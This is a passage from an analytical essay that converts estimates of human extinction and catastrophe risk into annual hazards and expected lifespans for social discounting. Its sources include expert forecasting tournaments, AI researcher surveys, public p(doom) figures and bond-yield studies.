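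The counts also treat each state as a separate trial, but a discount rate for a global problem depends on the chance that all states fail together. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* puts the effective number of separate political units, weighted by population, at about 15, down from about a thousand 5,000 years ago. If 15 independent states each had Arbesman's hazard, one would end about every 15 years, but the chance of all 15 ending within the same century would be about 1 in 4 million.

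The collapses of connected states are not independent events. The Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, including the Hittite Empire, broke down over several decades around 1177 BCE. But in Taagepera's tables, Shang China, far outside that network, lasted until 1122 BCE. A modern breakdown might spread that far. Kemp and his co-authors, quoted in Resilience, worry that instability in a superpower such as the United States could spread across borders, as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 did.

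Scheffer and colleagues left out states after 1800, partly because many still exist and partly because Scheffer thinks modern states behave fundamentally differently. He also told the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones. Both statements are reasonable, but if the differences are fundamental, a hazard measured on premodern states can't be applied directly to modern ones.

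The world as a whole is only one case. Harper observes that the world-system has never collapsed, and the likelihood method used for the fossil record can turn this into an upper limit on the hazard. For 5,000 years of unbroken survival, the limit at a relative likelihood of one in ten is 0.046 percent a year, less than half of Stern's 0.1 percent. But for most of that time the Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia, so a single collapse could not easily have reached everyone. Counting only the 500 years or so since regular ocean voyages linked the continents raises the limit to 0.46 percent, which counts against a hazard of 1 percent a year but not against 0.1 percent.

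## Expert estimates of human-caused catastrophe

Humanity has not lived with nuclear weapons, biotechnology or AI for long enough to estimate their hazard from its own survival, so estimates have to rely on judgement. Several authors and panels have estimated the combined risk from all causes of catastrophe. Converted to constant yearly hazards, their figures imply a mean wait of between 144 and about 7,800 years before a catastrophe. Much of that spread arises because they were forecasting different events.

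### Four estimates from before 2022

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30 percent. This implies a constant hazard of 0.071 percent a year (−ln 0.7 / 500), or a mean lifespan of about 1,400 years. Leslie was a leading defender of the doomsday argument, which raises the estimated probability of early extinction. If the argument raised his estimate, people who reject it should consider the estimate too high.

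Martin Rees gave present-day civilization even odds of surviving the century, which is equivalent to a hazard of 0.69 percent a year and a mean survival time of 144 years. Freeman and Groom make the same conversion and compare the result with Stern's 0.1 percent. They thereby treat Rees's odds as odds of human extinction, but a serious enough setback could end present-day civilization while billions of people lived on. Since extinction would end civilization too, Rees's odds imply an extinction hazard of at most 0.69 percent a year, and his own figure for extinction could have been a small fraction of that.

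*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal poll at a conference in Oxford, where participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The overall figure for extinction was 19 percent. Over the 92 years from 2008, that comes to 0.23 percent a year and a mean lifespan of about 440 years. The respondents were not a neutral sample, since they had chosen to attend a four-day meeting about global catastrophes.

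Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century. This is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.18 percent a year, or an average wait of about 550 years. Some existential catastrophes would leave survivors, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. He attributes nearly all of the risk to human activity, including 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

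Ord offers his numbers only as a guide to "the right order of magnitude". If that allows for an error of a factor of three either way, the chance of catastrophe could be from 5.6 to 50 percent a century, which corresponds to a mean wait of about 1,750 to 144 years. That range includes both Stern's 9.5 percent a century and Rees's even odds.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people the same kinds of questions, gave them months to debate, and offered them money for good work. According to the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants were experts in fields related to existential risk. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics, over periods of up to about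 two years.

Bridget Williams, writing for the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar reverses the numbers in another of the institute's posts, but her own tables list 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right.

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team. The organizers gave prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Accuracy on short-term questions is easy to reward because organizers can wait for the outcome and then score each answer, often by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 20 percent forecast for an event that didn't happen would score 0.04, and lower scores are better.

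That can't work for extinction by 2100, because participants would wait most of a lifetime for their money if humanity survived, and nobody could pay them if it didn't.

For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the actual forecasts. Tetlock (2022) recommends such measures in *Improving judgments of existential risk* as a supplement to ordinary scoring, because feedback on existential risk comes so slowly. In an earlier randomized experiment, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes, though researchers could check this only on questions whose outcomes were known.

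The method's weakness is that it rewards participants for knowing what their colleagues think. If the group underestimates a danger, a participant can score perfectly by predicting that mistake. The score also gives participants little direct reason to be careful with their own forecasts.

People with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, but this is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another's answers. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know each other's opinions, since they are a fairly small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

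### What the two groups predicted

The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than the death of everyone.

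The experts' 6 percent chance of extinction over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is equivalent to a hazard of 0.079 percent a year and a mean lifespan of about 1,260 years. The superforecasters' 1 percent is equivalent to 0.013 percent a year and about 7,800 years. The mean time until a catastrophe is about 350 years under the experts' estimate and about 820 under the superforecasters'.

The experts' figure for extinction is six times the superforecasters', but their figure for catastrophe is only 2.2 times as high. Dividing extinction by catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often each group expected a catastrophe to finish off the species. The answer is 30 percent of the time for the experts and 11 percent for the superforecasters. They therefore disagreed at least as much about whether people would survive a catastrophe as about whether one would happen. (The division is only rough, because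 the median person on one question need not be the median person on the other.)

Superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100 but only a 0.074 percent chance that they would cause extinction. A government that counted the whole 4 percent as an extinction hazard would overstate that hazard by a factor of about 54. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave close to 3 billion survivors. Other modelers expect much less smoke and a milder outcome.

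The experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55 percent, more than seven times the superforecasters'. The two groups' estimates were closer in percentage points for nuclear war than for any other risk, and the institute lists it as the risk on which they agreed most closely. But a mean lifespan depends on the ratio between estimates, so a sevenfold disagreement changes it as much when the probabilities are small as when they are large.

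The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters sum to 0.47 percent, of which AI contributes 0.38, but they gave 1 percent when asked about all causes at once. Medians need not add up, and some of the difference could reflect dangers that nobody had listed. Using 0.47 percent instead of 1 percent raises the implied mean lifespan from 7,800 years to about 16,500.

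Their forecasts for natural disasters, unlike the other figures, can be checked against the fossil record, and they are consistent with it. They put the chance of extinction from non-human causes by 2100 at 0.0043 percent, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year. This is well below the fossil record's upper limits of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 a year.

The superforecasters expected the hazard of extinction to rise after 2030. They put the chance of extinction at 0.01 percent by 2030, 0.3 percent by 2050 and 1 percent by 2100, or roughly 0.001 percent a year until 2030 and 0.014 percent a year after that. Their hazard for catastrophe stays between about 0.10 and 0.15 percent a year throughout. They seem to have thought that the means of killing a tenth of humanity already existed, but that the means of killing everyone mostly did not yet exist. A mean lifespan of 7,800 years assumes that their average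 hazard up to 2100 continues forever, which they never claimed.

### Why the groups did not converge

According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at estimates both groups could accept. But few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

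In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so the longer it would be before events might embarrass them. For example, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

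Some participants may also have failed to agree because they hardly talked to each other. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled long written exchanges that took more time than they had expected. One described a team of about a dozen people, most of them known only by anonymous usernames. Their feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then the details had faded from memory.

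Both explanations are probably partly right. The sixfold gap in the extinction forecasts remained after four months of paid debate, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would produce a number that neither group believed.

### The estimates on one scale

In the table, "by 2100" means 92 years for the Oxford survey and 78 years for the tournament.

| Estimate | Event | Stated probability | Implied annual hazard | Mean wait if the hazard lasted |
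|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 30 percent in 500 years | 0.071 percent | 1,400 years |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction | 19 percent by 2100 | 0.23 percent | 440 years |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | 6 percent by 2100 | 0.079 percent | 1,260 years |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 1 percent by 2100 | 0.013 percent | 7,800 years |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 0.18 percent | 550 years |
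| Tournament experts, 2022 | Death of over 10 percent of humanity | 20 percent by 2100 | 0.29 percent | 350 years |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10 percent of humanity | 9 percent by 2100 | 0.12 percent | 820 years |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilization | 50 percent in 100 years | 0.69 percent | 144 years |
| Stern's hazard term | Extinction | | 0.1 percent | 1,000 years |
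| Green Book's hazard term | Mixed | | 1 percent | 100 years |

These estimates support Stern less than they first appear to. Six of the eight give a mean wait of between 350 and 1,400 years, on either side of his 1,000, but only three of those six are for extinction, the event Stern's team meant. The superforecasters' hazard closest to his 0.1 percent is for the death of a tenth of humanity, and their hazard for extinction is about an eighth of his.

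The four estimates of extinction alone range from 0.013 to 0.23 percent a year, an eighteenfold difference. Stern's figure of 0.1 percent is within this range but higher than three of the four estimates. It implies a 7.5 percent chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100, close to the experts' 6 percent. It is therefore reasonable by specialists' standards, though somewhat pessimistic, and very pessimistic by superforecasters' standards.

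The Green Book's hazard of 1 percent a year is higher than every estimate in the table, including Rees's for the end of civilization. Treated as the risk of extinction, it would mean a 54 percent chance that humanity dies out between 2022 and 2100, which is nine times the experts' median. It is still more than three times the experts' rate if it is treated as the risk of a global catastrophe.

The estimates are also less independent than they look in a table. Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, and the tournament's organizers gave participants earlier estimates of AI risk, including his, as background reading. If early estimates influence later ones, their agreement partly reflects that influence. Leslie's figure may be close to the tournament experts' by little more than coincidence, since his forecast covered five centuries and theirs covered less than one.

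### Who answered, and how the question was put

People who think extinction is very unlikely seldom make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists will probably lean towards high estimates. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. The dropout rate was 51 percent among the experts and 19 percent among the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement argued that the experts who agreed to join such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to arguments for high risk.

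The experts may still be right. They might worry about extinction because they know more about it, and people who join a movement after looking at the evidence will have the same opinions as people who absorb them from friends. But the 6 percent median comes from a particular group of volunteers, and there is no way to tell how different it would be in a representative sample of specialists.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war. They may have had a good general reason, such as low confidence in governments. The pattern could equally come from temperament, with some people more inclined than others to see the world as dangerous. If so, separate estimates for several dangers provide less information than the number of answers suggests.

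The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the superforecasters' median is only about twice the lower end. This range understates the uncertainty because it measures how much the median would change if the organizers recruited a different set of similar superforecasters, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

The wording of the question can affect estimates far more than the choice of respondents. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Those who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5 percent, and those who answered in odds gave 1 in 15 million. If both are forecasts for 2100, the first implies a mean lifespan of about 1,500 years and the second more than a billion. The two versions also included different examples of probabilities, which may explain some of the difference.

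An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's answers differed by a factor of 750,000, and even a tenfold difference among participants would exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. A government that wants to base a hazard term on a survey should at least ask the question both ways.

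### What a track record can show

Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about which group's estimate is better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving until then and the experts gave it 94 percent, so survival would favor the superforecasters by odds of only 1.05 to 1. Humanity would have to survive for about 3,500 years to provide ten-to-one evidence for the superforecasters' hazard over the experts'.

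Catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to learn from than extinction, because people will be alive to consider the evidence. If one occurs by 2100, it will favor the experts' estimates by 2.2 to 1.

Researchers can check whether people who forecast ordinary events well also agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known so far. Experts working in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did much better than the surveyed graduates, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's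 medians to any one author's guess.

People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't show whether 1 percent or 6 percent is closer to the truth. Even a strong correlation might not have settled this, because people who are good at predicting the price of hydrogen in 2024 may not be good at predicting a global catastrophe.

Rules that assume no change also do well on the resolved questions, partly because many of those questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Such a rule would forecast no extinction every year and would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

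The forecasts are also getting old. Karger and colleagues published them in 2025, but participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The questions resolved so far give one reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

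The superforecasters were further from the truth than the experts about how quickly AI would improve, which matters because AI makes up most of the extinction risk that the superforecasters assigned to named causes. They could still be right that AI won't kill everyone. Nor were the experts better at forecasting technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did.

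## Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Published estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it range from less than 0.01 percent to 99 percent. Many have no date, so they can't be converted to an expected lifespan. Most of those with dates convert to a mean wait of 95 to 20,500 years before catastrophe, and the choice of period can affect the result as much as the probability does.

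### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the largest surveys on the subject. In autumn 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 15 percent of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It used three versions of this question and showed each respondent at most one.

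| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |

Only the last version specifies a time period. Its median answer of 5 percent converts to a hazard of 0.05 percent a year and a mean wait of about 1,950 years. The mean answer is higher, at 14.4 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. It converts to a hazard of 0.16 percent a year and a mean wait of about 640 years. At least a quarter of respondents gave about 20 percent or more, which implies a mean wait of 450 years or less.

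All of these figures include permanent disempowerment, so the researchers' hazard for extinction alone must be lower than 0.05 percent, by an unknown amount.

The answers are also not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so the second version should have drawn lower estimates than the first, but its median was twice as high. Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey too. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach even odds for every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI are not necessarily good forecasters.

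AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10 percent replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the removal of people invited by mistake. The median answer to the first version doubled to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

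The doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few answers change. Across the three versions, only 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent.

The new median of 10 percent does not cover a specific period. If adding a 100-year limit made as little difference as it did in 2023, 10 percent would convert to a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year and an expected duration of about 950 years for civilization, close to Stern's figures.

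The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the estimate. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard answered nearly the same question, and their median fell in the 40 to 60 percent bracket.

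### Forecasting panels

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports only a figure of nearly 3 percent, as if it were the tournament's overall result. Assuming a constant annual risk over the 78 years, the experts' figure converts to 0.039 percent a year, or an expected time to extinction of about 2,560 years. The superforecasters' figure converts to 0.0049 percent a year, or about 20,500 years.

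Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026. AI contributed about 3 points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Those 3 points alone convert to an expected duration for civilization of about 2,430 years, close to the tournament experts' figure.

The organizers of the tournament now run a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow one, and it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one. The median expert's forecasts were:

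| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

Over the 74 years to 2100, the last row's 2 percent chance of catastrophe under slow progress converts to 0.027 percent a year, or a mean wait of about 3,660 years. The 10 percent chance under rapid progress converts to 0.14 percent a year, or about 700 years. Each figure applies only if its scenario happens. If rapid progress had a one-in-four chance and slow progress were the only alternative, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 percent, and the mean wait would be about 1,800 years.

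These figures are mean waiting times until a catastrophe, not until extinction, and the hazard changes over time. Under rapid progress, the experts' median estimates imply a hazard of about 0.25 percent a year until 2030, 0.21 percent from then until 2050, and 0.11 percent for the rest of the century. If the hazard kept falling, the mean wait would be longer than 700 years.

A looser definition of catastrophe can produce much higher probabilities. IDM also describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. A 10 percent chance over five years would imply an expected wait of 47 years. But the study counted a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, and humanity would survive any of these.

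### Why the period decides the result

The mean lifespan implied by a stated probability is proportional to the period that the probability covers. If a forecaster gives the same probability for a century instead of a decade, the implied mean lifespan is ten times as long.

| Stated probability | Mean lifespan if it covers 10 years | Mean lifespan if it covers 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 195 years | 1,950 years |
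| 10 percent | 95 years | 950 years |
| 25 percent | 35 years | 350 years |
| 50 percent | 14 years | 144 years |

A forecast of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe over a century implies a lower average annual risk than a forecast of 5 percent over a decade, even though the first figure is five times as large.

Public estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)", often leave out the time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions figures of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher. Without a time period, these figures can't be converted to a yearly hazard. A figure of 10 percent could mean a 10 percent chance that AI ever destroys humanity. But any constant hazard above zero makes extinction certain in the end, so anyone who holds that view must believe that the hazard eventually falls towards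 zero.

Many researchers in the 2023 survey seem to believe something like this. Limiting the question to 100 years left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than 2 points, so taken literally, their answers place nearly all the danger within the next century. They would then expect most futures that survive the century to last much longer than the 1,950 years in the conversion. But respondents may have hardly noticed the time limit.

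### Named researchers and skeptics

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This implies a hazard of at least 1.05 percent a year and a mean lifespan of at most 95 years, very close to the Green Book's figures.

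The newspaper gives the period for Hubinger's estimate as "within the next decade" in the article but as "this decade" in the summary above it. If "this decade" ends in December 2030, the same 10 percent covers a little over four years and implies a lifespan of about 41 years, less than half of what it implies over a full ten years.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). His agreement adds a little weight to Hubinger's number, but he was judging a figure already in the news and did not calculate his own.

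Other researchers gave a probability without a time frame. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. Both spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they aren't representative. Irving's even odds would imply that civilization can be expected to last 14 years if they covered a decade, and 144 years if they covered a century.

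Many of the strongest warnings include no number at all:

- Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports.
- Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, compares the current path to Russian roulette.
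- Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects percentages and argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. His claim depends on somebody building it, so even a probability of 100 percent would give no lifespan without a date for that event.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a 2025 statement by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. He said that the chief executives of the AI companies see a "significant probability" that whoever wins their race will cause human extinction. "Significant" could mean 2 percent or 50 percent, so the statement can't be compared with either discount rate.

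Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts the chance below 0.01 percent, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that such disagreements arise partly because many skilled AI researchers know little about the main safety arguments. This is a reason to discount some low estimates, but not those of people who know the arguments and reject them.

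Eric Xing, who has doctorates in computer science and microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily make a virus that kills everyone. He argues that a design is not enough, because the temperature, sequence and environment all have to be right during production. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of AI catastrophe. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes both.

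Xing's point is a good reason to lower the estimate for engineered viruses, but Hinton thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in countless other ways. Khlaaf is right that the numbers are hard to test, since ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against a 10 percent forecast. That is a reason to put less trust in all the estimates, including the low ones.

### Comparison with 0.1 and 1 percent

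The table includes Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century.

| Estimate | Event caused by AI | Stated probability | Implied annual hazard | Mean wait if the hazard lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38 percent by 2100 | 0.0049 percent | 20,500 years |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3 percent by 2100 | 0.039 percent | 2,560 years |
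| Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 3 percent by 2100 | 0.041 percent | 2,430 years |
| AI researchers' median, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5 percent in 100 years | 0.051 percent | 1,950 years |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 10 percent in 100 years | 0.11 percent | 950 years |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | over 10 percent in 10 years | over 1.05 percent | under 95 years |

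The superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from AI would account for a twentieth of Stern's 0.1 percent, and the AI experts' estimate for about two fifths. Ord's estimate would slightly exceed Stern's full rate, though it includes some catastrophes that leave survivors. AI could therefore account for much of the man-made danger needed to reach Stern's rate, but only if the specialists' estimates are used.

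None of the estimates for a century or longer comes near 1 percent a year. Hubinger's estimate does, but it covers only ten years. A constant rate of 1 percent would require the same risk to recur every decade, which would give humanity a 65 percent chance of dying out within a century. Someone who thinks of AI as a single dangerous transition would not expect the risk to recur like this.

### What interest rates might reveal

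Financial markets provide evidence from how people save, rather than from what they say in surveys. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to test whether investors expect AI to transform the world. They apply the Ramsey rule to savers' decisions, replacing the social discount rate with the real interest rate.

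If people expect extinction, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher return. If they expect to be much richer, they would rather spend now, which also raises the rate. Both fear and optimism about AI should therefore push real rates up. Chow and colleagues define transformative growth as more than 30 percent a year. With μ = 1, expecting that much growth instead of 2 percent would add at least 28 percentage points to the rate.

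Extinction has a smaller effect. The risk of extinction before a bond pays out raises the bond's yield, the yearly return at its current price, by the implied annual hazard. If the real yield without that risk were 2 percent, a safe bond paying £100 in 30 years would sell for about £55. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year would lower the price to about £53, and a hazard of 1 percent would lower it to about £41. A 10 percent risk confined to the next decade would add 1.05 percentage points to a ten-year yield but only 0.35 points to a 30-year yield.

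Chow and colleagues support the growth half of the argument with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. Nobody can run a similar comparison for extinction. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong.

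The test is better at ruling out a belief in explosive growth than at measuring a small extinction hazard. Stern's 0.1 percent would change the rate by 0.1 percentage points, which ordinary changes in growth expectations or government borrowing could easily hide. Even the Green Book's full percentage point could be offset if investors expected slower growth.

Several objections apply even to large effects. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing", which is a problem for a formula with a single growth rate, g. For example, growth that brings new goods worth saving for may not make an extra pound less valuable. A trader who expects extinction also gains little from being right unless other investors come to agree with her before it happens. Finally, fear of a disaster that leaves survivors poorer lowers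 safe interest rates, which could cancel out the effect of fear of extinction.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Looking at how yields change around AI model releases avoids some of these problems, because most other influences on rates aren't timed to the releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined US government bond yields around 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted for at least 15 trading days. They should have risen if each new model had made investors expect extinction or explosive growth sooner.

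Using a simple version of their model, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average AI release either lowered the yearly probability of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.132 percentage points, lowered expected growth, or did some of both. Doom is extinction, and bliss is growth so fast that scarcity ends. They can't use bond prices to tell the two apart, because money saved for later is worthless if everyone is dead and unnecessary if everyone has all they want.

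A fall of 0.132 points is larger than Stern's hazard. If all 15 falls were permanent and reflected only doom or bliss, investors must have initially put the yearly probability of one or the other at 2 percent or more. If they reflected only growth, with μ = 1, expected growth would have dropped by 2 percentage points, enough to eliminate the growth that the Treasury used to assume. Both are hard to believe, so the yields probably recovered between releases or moved partly for other reasons.

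In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) study a larger sample of 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and again find that long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that crowdsourced forecasters treated as good news about the pace of AI progress. Investors do seem to react to AI, but by Chow and colleagues' argument, faster progress should have raised yields.

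*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and closed ones. The combined effect of all releases may therefore be small. Extinction risk alone cannot easily explain the difference, since investors would have to believe that one kind of release made humanity safer and the other put it in more danger. Even if they did, the yields would reflect only how the perceived hazard changed, not whether it started nearer 0.1 or 1 percent.

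## What happens when the hazard changes or is unknown

The formula 1/h gives civilization's expected lifespan only if the yearly hazard h is constant and its size is known. Neither condition holds for extinction, since published estimates of the risk from AI alone differ by a factor of more than 200, and many people who worry about AI expect the danger to rise or fall. Allowing for an uncertain or changing hazard can raise the expected lifespan from hundreds of years to hundreds of thousands, or even make it infinite, while hardly changing the chance of surviving the next few decades.

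### Two possible hazards

When the hazard is unknown, civilization's mean lifespan is the average of its mean lifespans under each possible hazard, weighted by probability. Suppose an official thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1 percent a year, as in the Green Book, or 0.001 percent, which is close to one of the fossil record's limits on natural extinction. Civilization lasts a mean of 100 years in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so its mean lifespan is about 50,000 years. Dividing 1 by the average hazard, about 0.5 percent, wrongly gives 200 years, because the hazard isn't 0.5 percent in either case.

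Averaging the hazards first never gives too long a lifespan, and it gives too short a one whenever the hazards differ. For two equally likely hazards a and b, the true mean divided by the shortcut's answer is

(a + b)² / 4ab

The top exceeds the bottom by (a − b)², which can't be negative, so the ratio is never below 1. Here it is about 250. The same holds for any number of hazards with any probabilities, because 1/h is a curve that bends upward. If m is the average hazard, the curve is never below the straight line that touches it at m:

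1/h ≥ 1/m − (h − m)/m²

The last term averages to zero, so the average of 1/h is at least 1/m.

The official's overall hazard also falls over time, even though both possible hazards are constant. A civilization that faces a 1 percent hazard rarely lasts 500 years, so people who get that far have good reason to think they face the lower hazard.

| Years survived | Chance of getting this far | Probability that the hazard is 1 percent | Effective yearly hazard from then on |
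|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 50 percent | 0.50 percent |
| 100 | 68.3 percent | 27 percent | 0.27 percent |
| 200 | 56.7 percent | 12 percent | 0.12 percent |
| 500 | 50.1 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.008 percent |
| 1,000 | 49.5 percent | 0.005 percent | 0.001 percent |

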